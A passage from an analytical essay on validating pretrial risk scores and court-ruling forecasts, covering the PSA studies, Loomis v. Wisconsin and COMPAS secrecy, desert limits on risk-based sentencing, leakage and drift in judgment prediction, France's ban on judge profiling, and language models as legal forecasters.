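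This is why the score's accuracy before deployment did not establish its effect in use. Validation checks only whether the score predicts behavior. For the score to bring a benefit, judges must also change their decisions because of it, and those changes must alter what defendants do. The same conditions apply to sepsis tools, but early antibiotics are known to help, whereas the benefit of cash bail was also in doubt.

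Imai and colleagues (2026) propose scores that compare what would happen under each decision. A university deciding whom to tutor should similarly choose the students whom tutoring would help. Bail does not benefit a defendant who would behave well either way, or the public if the defendant would offend either way, and it could make matters worse for some people. Nobody observes the same person under both decisions, so such a score needs either randomized data or strong assumptions.

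One county is also a narrow basis for general conclusions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first Dane County analysis covered a single judge. That judge was usually more lenient than the PSA, whereas judges in the Utah study of 9,855 cases were often stricter. In 52.7% of all cases, the Utah judges set cash bail without seeing the score when the PSA would have recommended release, compared with 46.1% when they saw it. The same score may therefore push decisions in opposite directions in different courts.

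### The right to contest a score

A defendant's right to challenge the evidence has no counterpart in device regulation. Eric Loomis tested how far that right extends to a risk score in a Wisconsin case. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the rating when refusing probation and imposed sentences of four and seven years, with a total of six years in confinement. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept the weights secret.

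The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in July 2016. Loomis had seen the score and the report's 21 questions and answers, and could correct any errors or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The court also noted that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*) and declined the case in June 2017.

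The court's reasoning protects defendants against a wrong input but not against a bad formula. Loomis could confirm the 12 earlier arrests listed in the report, but he could not learn how much they added to his score or whether that amount was justified. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect his right to due process. Secrecy also seems to add little accuracy, since two inputs are enough to predict almost as well as COMPAS. The PSA's factors are public, so a defendant can at least see what went into the score.

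The court restricted how judges use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest racial disparities, that nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that its maker did not design it for sentencing.

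These warnings resemble the limitations in a device's labeling. But FDA would normally expect the maker to show before sale that a tool suits its intended use, whereas a Wisconsin court could keep using COMPAS at sentencing even though the tool had not been validated locally or designed for that purpose. The state's supreme court wanted jurisdictions to monitor such tools and adjust them as populations change, but it did not make continued use depend on the results. *Judging Risk* notes that criminal justice lacks the detailed rules on assessment criteria and review that other fields have.

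### Punishment for what a person did

Better validation would not answer the more basic objection that a sentence should fit the crime. The Wisconsin court listed four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. Risk of reoffending bears on some of these but not on retribution, and the court called a risk tool a "poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence. If two people commit the same burglary together and one gets a higher risk score because he is 19, he is not more blameworthy, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

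Slobogin (2021) defends risk scores within limits. Legislators would set a range of sentences according to what offenders deserve, and expert parole boards would use risk assessment to decide how long each person serves within it. If the range for a burglary were two to four years, a low-risk offender could leave after two years and a high-risk one after four. The range prevents a prediction from justifying ten years for a minor crime, and the system could reduce imprisonment if boards release most people early. The high-risk burglar would still serve two more years for something he has not done. How far validation can justify those years depends on whether one accepts that every sentence within the range is deserved.

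### Forecasting how a court will rule

Forecasts used by lawyers satisfy several conditions that risk scores do not. The ruling is usually public, the client benefits from an accurate forecast, and the lawyer owes the client a duty of care. Suppose a client claims $100,000, a trial would cost $20,000, and the other side offers $30,000. If the chance of winning is 60%, going to trial is worth $40,000 on average and the client should refuse the offer, but if it is 45%, going to trial is worth $25,000 and the client should accept. A high AUC is therefore not enough, and the forecast has to be calibrated.

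Published accuracy figures often come from tests that use information unavailable before the ruling. Aletras and colleagues (2016) predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation and were right in 79% of 584 cases. But they took their text, including the description of the facts, from the court's published judgments. Judges may select and phrase facts to support their conclusion, so the inputs can reveal the answer, as orders for antibiotics did for the first Epic model. A fair test uses only documents filed before the ruling. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and found that only about 7% actually forecast court decisions.

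The law also changes, sometimes in a day, when a higher court overrules a precedent. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with about 75% accuracy when they mixed older and newer cases, but only 58% to 68% when they trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used only earlier data to predict each US Supreme Court decision and were right in 70.2% of cases over almost two centuries. In recent decades, however, the court has reversed roughly two thirds of the decisions it reviewed, so always predicting reversal would do nearly as well for that period.

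Parties also change their behavior in response to a forecast, which can distort monitoring. For example, a tool might predict 80 clear disputes with 90% accuracy and 20 doubtful ones with 50%, for an overall accuracy of 82%. If lawyers trust the tool and settle the clear disputes, the court decides only the doubtful ones and the measured accuracy falls to 50%, although the tool is unchanged. Retraining it on those rulings would fit it to an unusual set of disputes. A vendor could instead record every forecast, including those for disputes that settle, and report accuracy separately for clear and doubtful disputes.

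Since March 2019, France has prohibited reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Forecasts based on the facts and the law remain legal. The French Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles could expose judges to pressure and encourage parties to choose courts strategically. Names can be quite informative. Medvedeva and colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. But the ban also hinders researchers who want to show that two judges treat similar people differently, which defendants and the public have good reason to know.

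### Language models

Language models can read a whole case file, which older tools could not, but no one has yet shown that this improves decisions about defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the Dane County judge with a language model would have led to more classification errors. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict better. But if bail affects only about 5% of defendants, better prediction would still change few outcomes.

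Legal reasoning and predicting judges are also different skills. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges did the opposite. A model that reasons more correctly than a judge can therefore be worse at predicting that judge's ruling. Asking it to predict the judge may help, but the user would still need to test whether it can.

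A language model's training data may also include the ruling or news reports about it. The safest test is to record the model's forecasts for pending cases and compare them with the outcomes. If it gives each of 100 claimants a 70% chance of winning, about 70 should win, give or take 9. A large law firm could run this test on its own cases before relying on the tool, and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.
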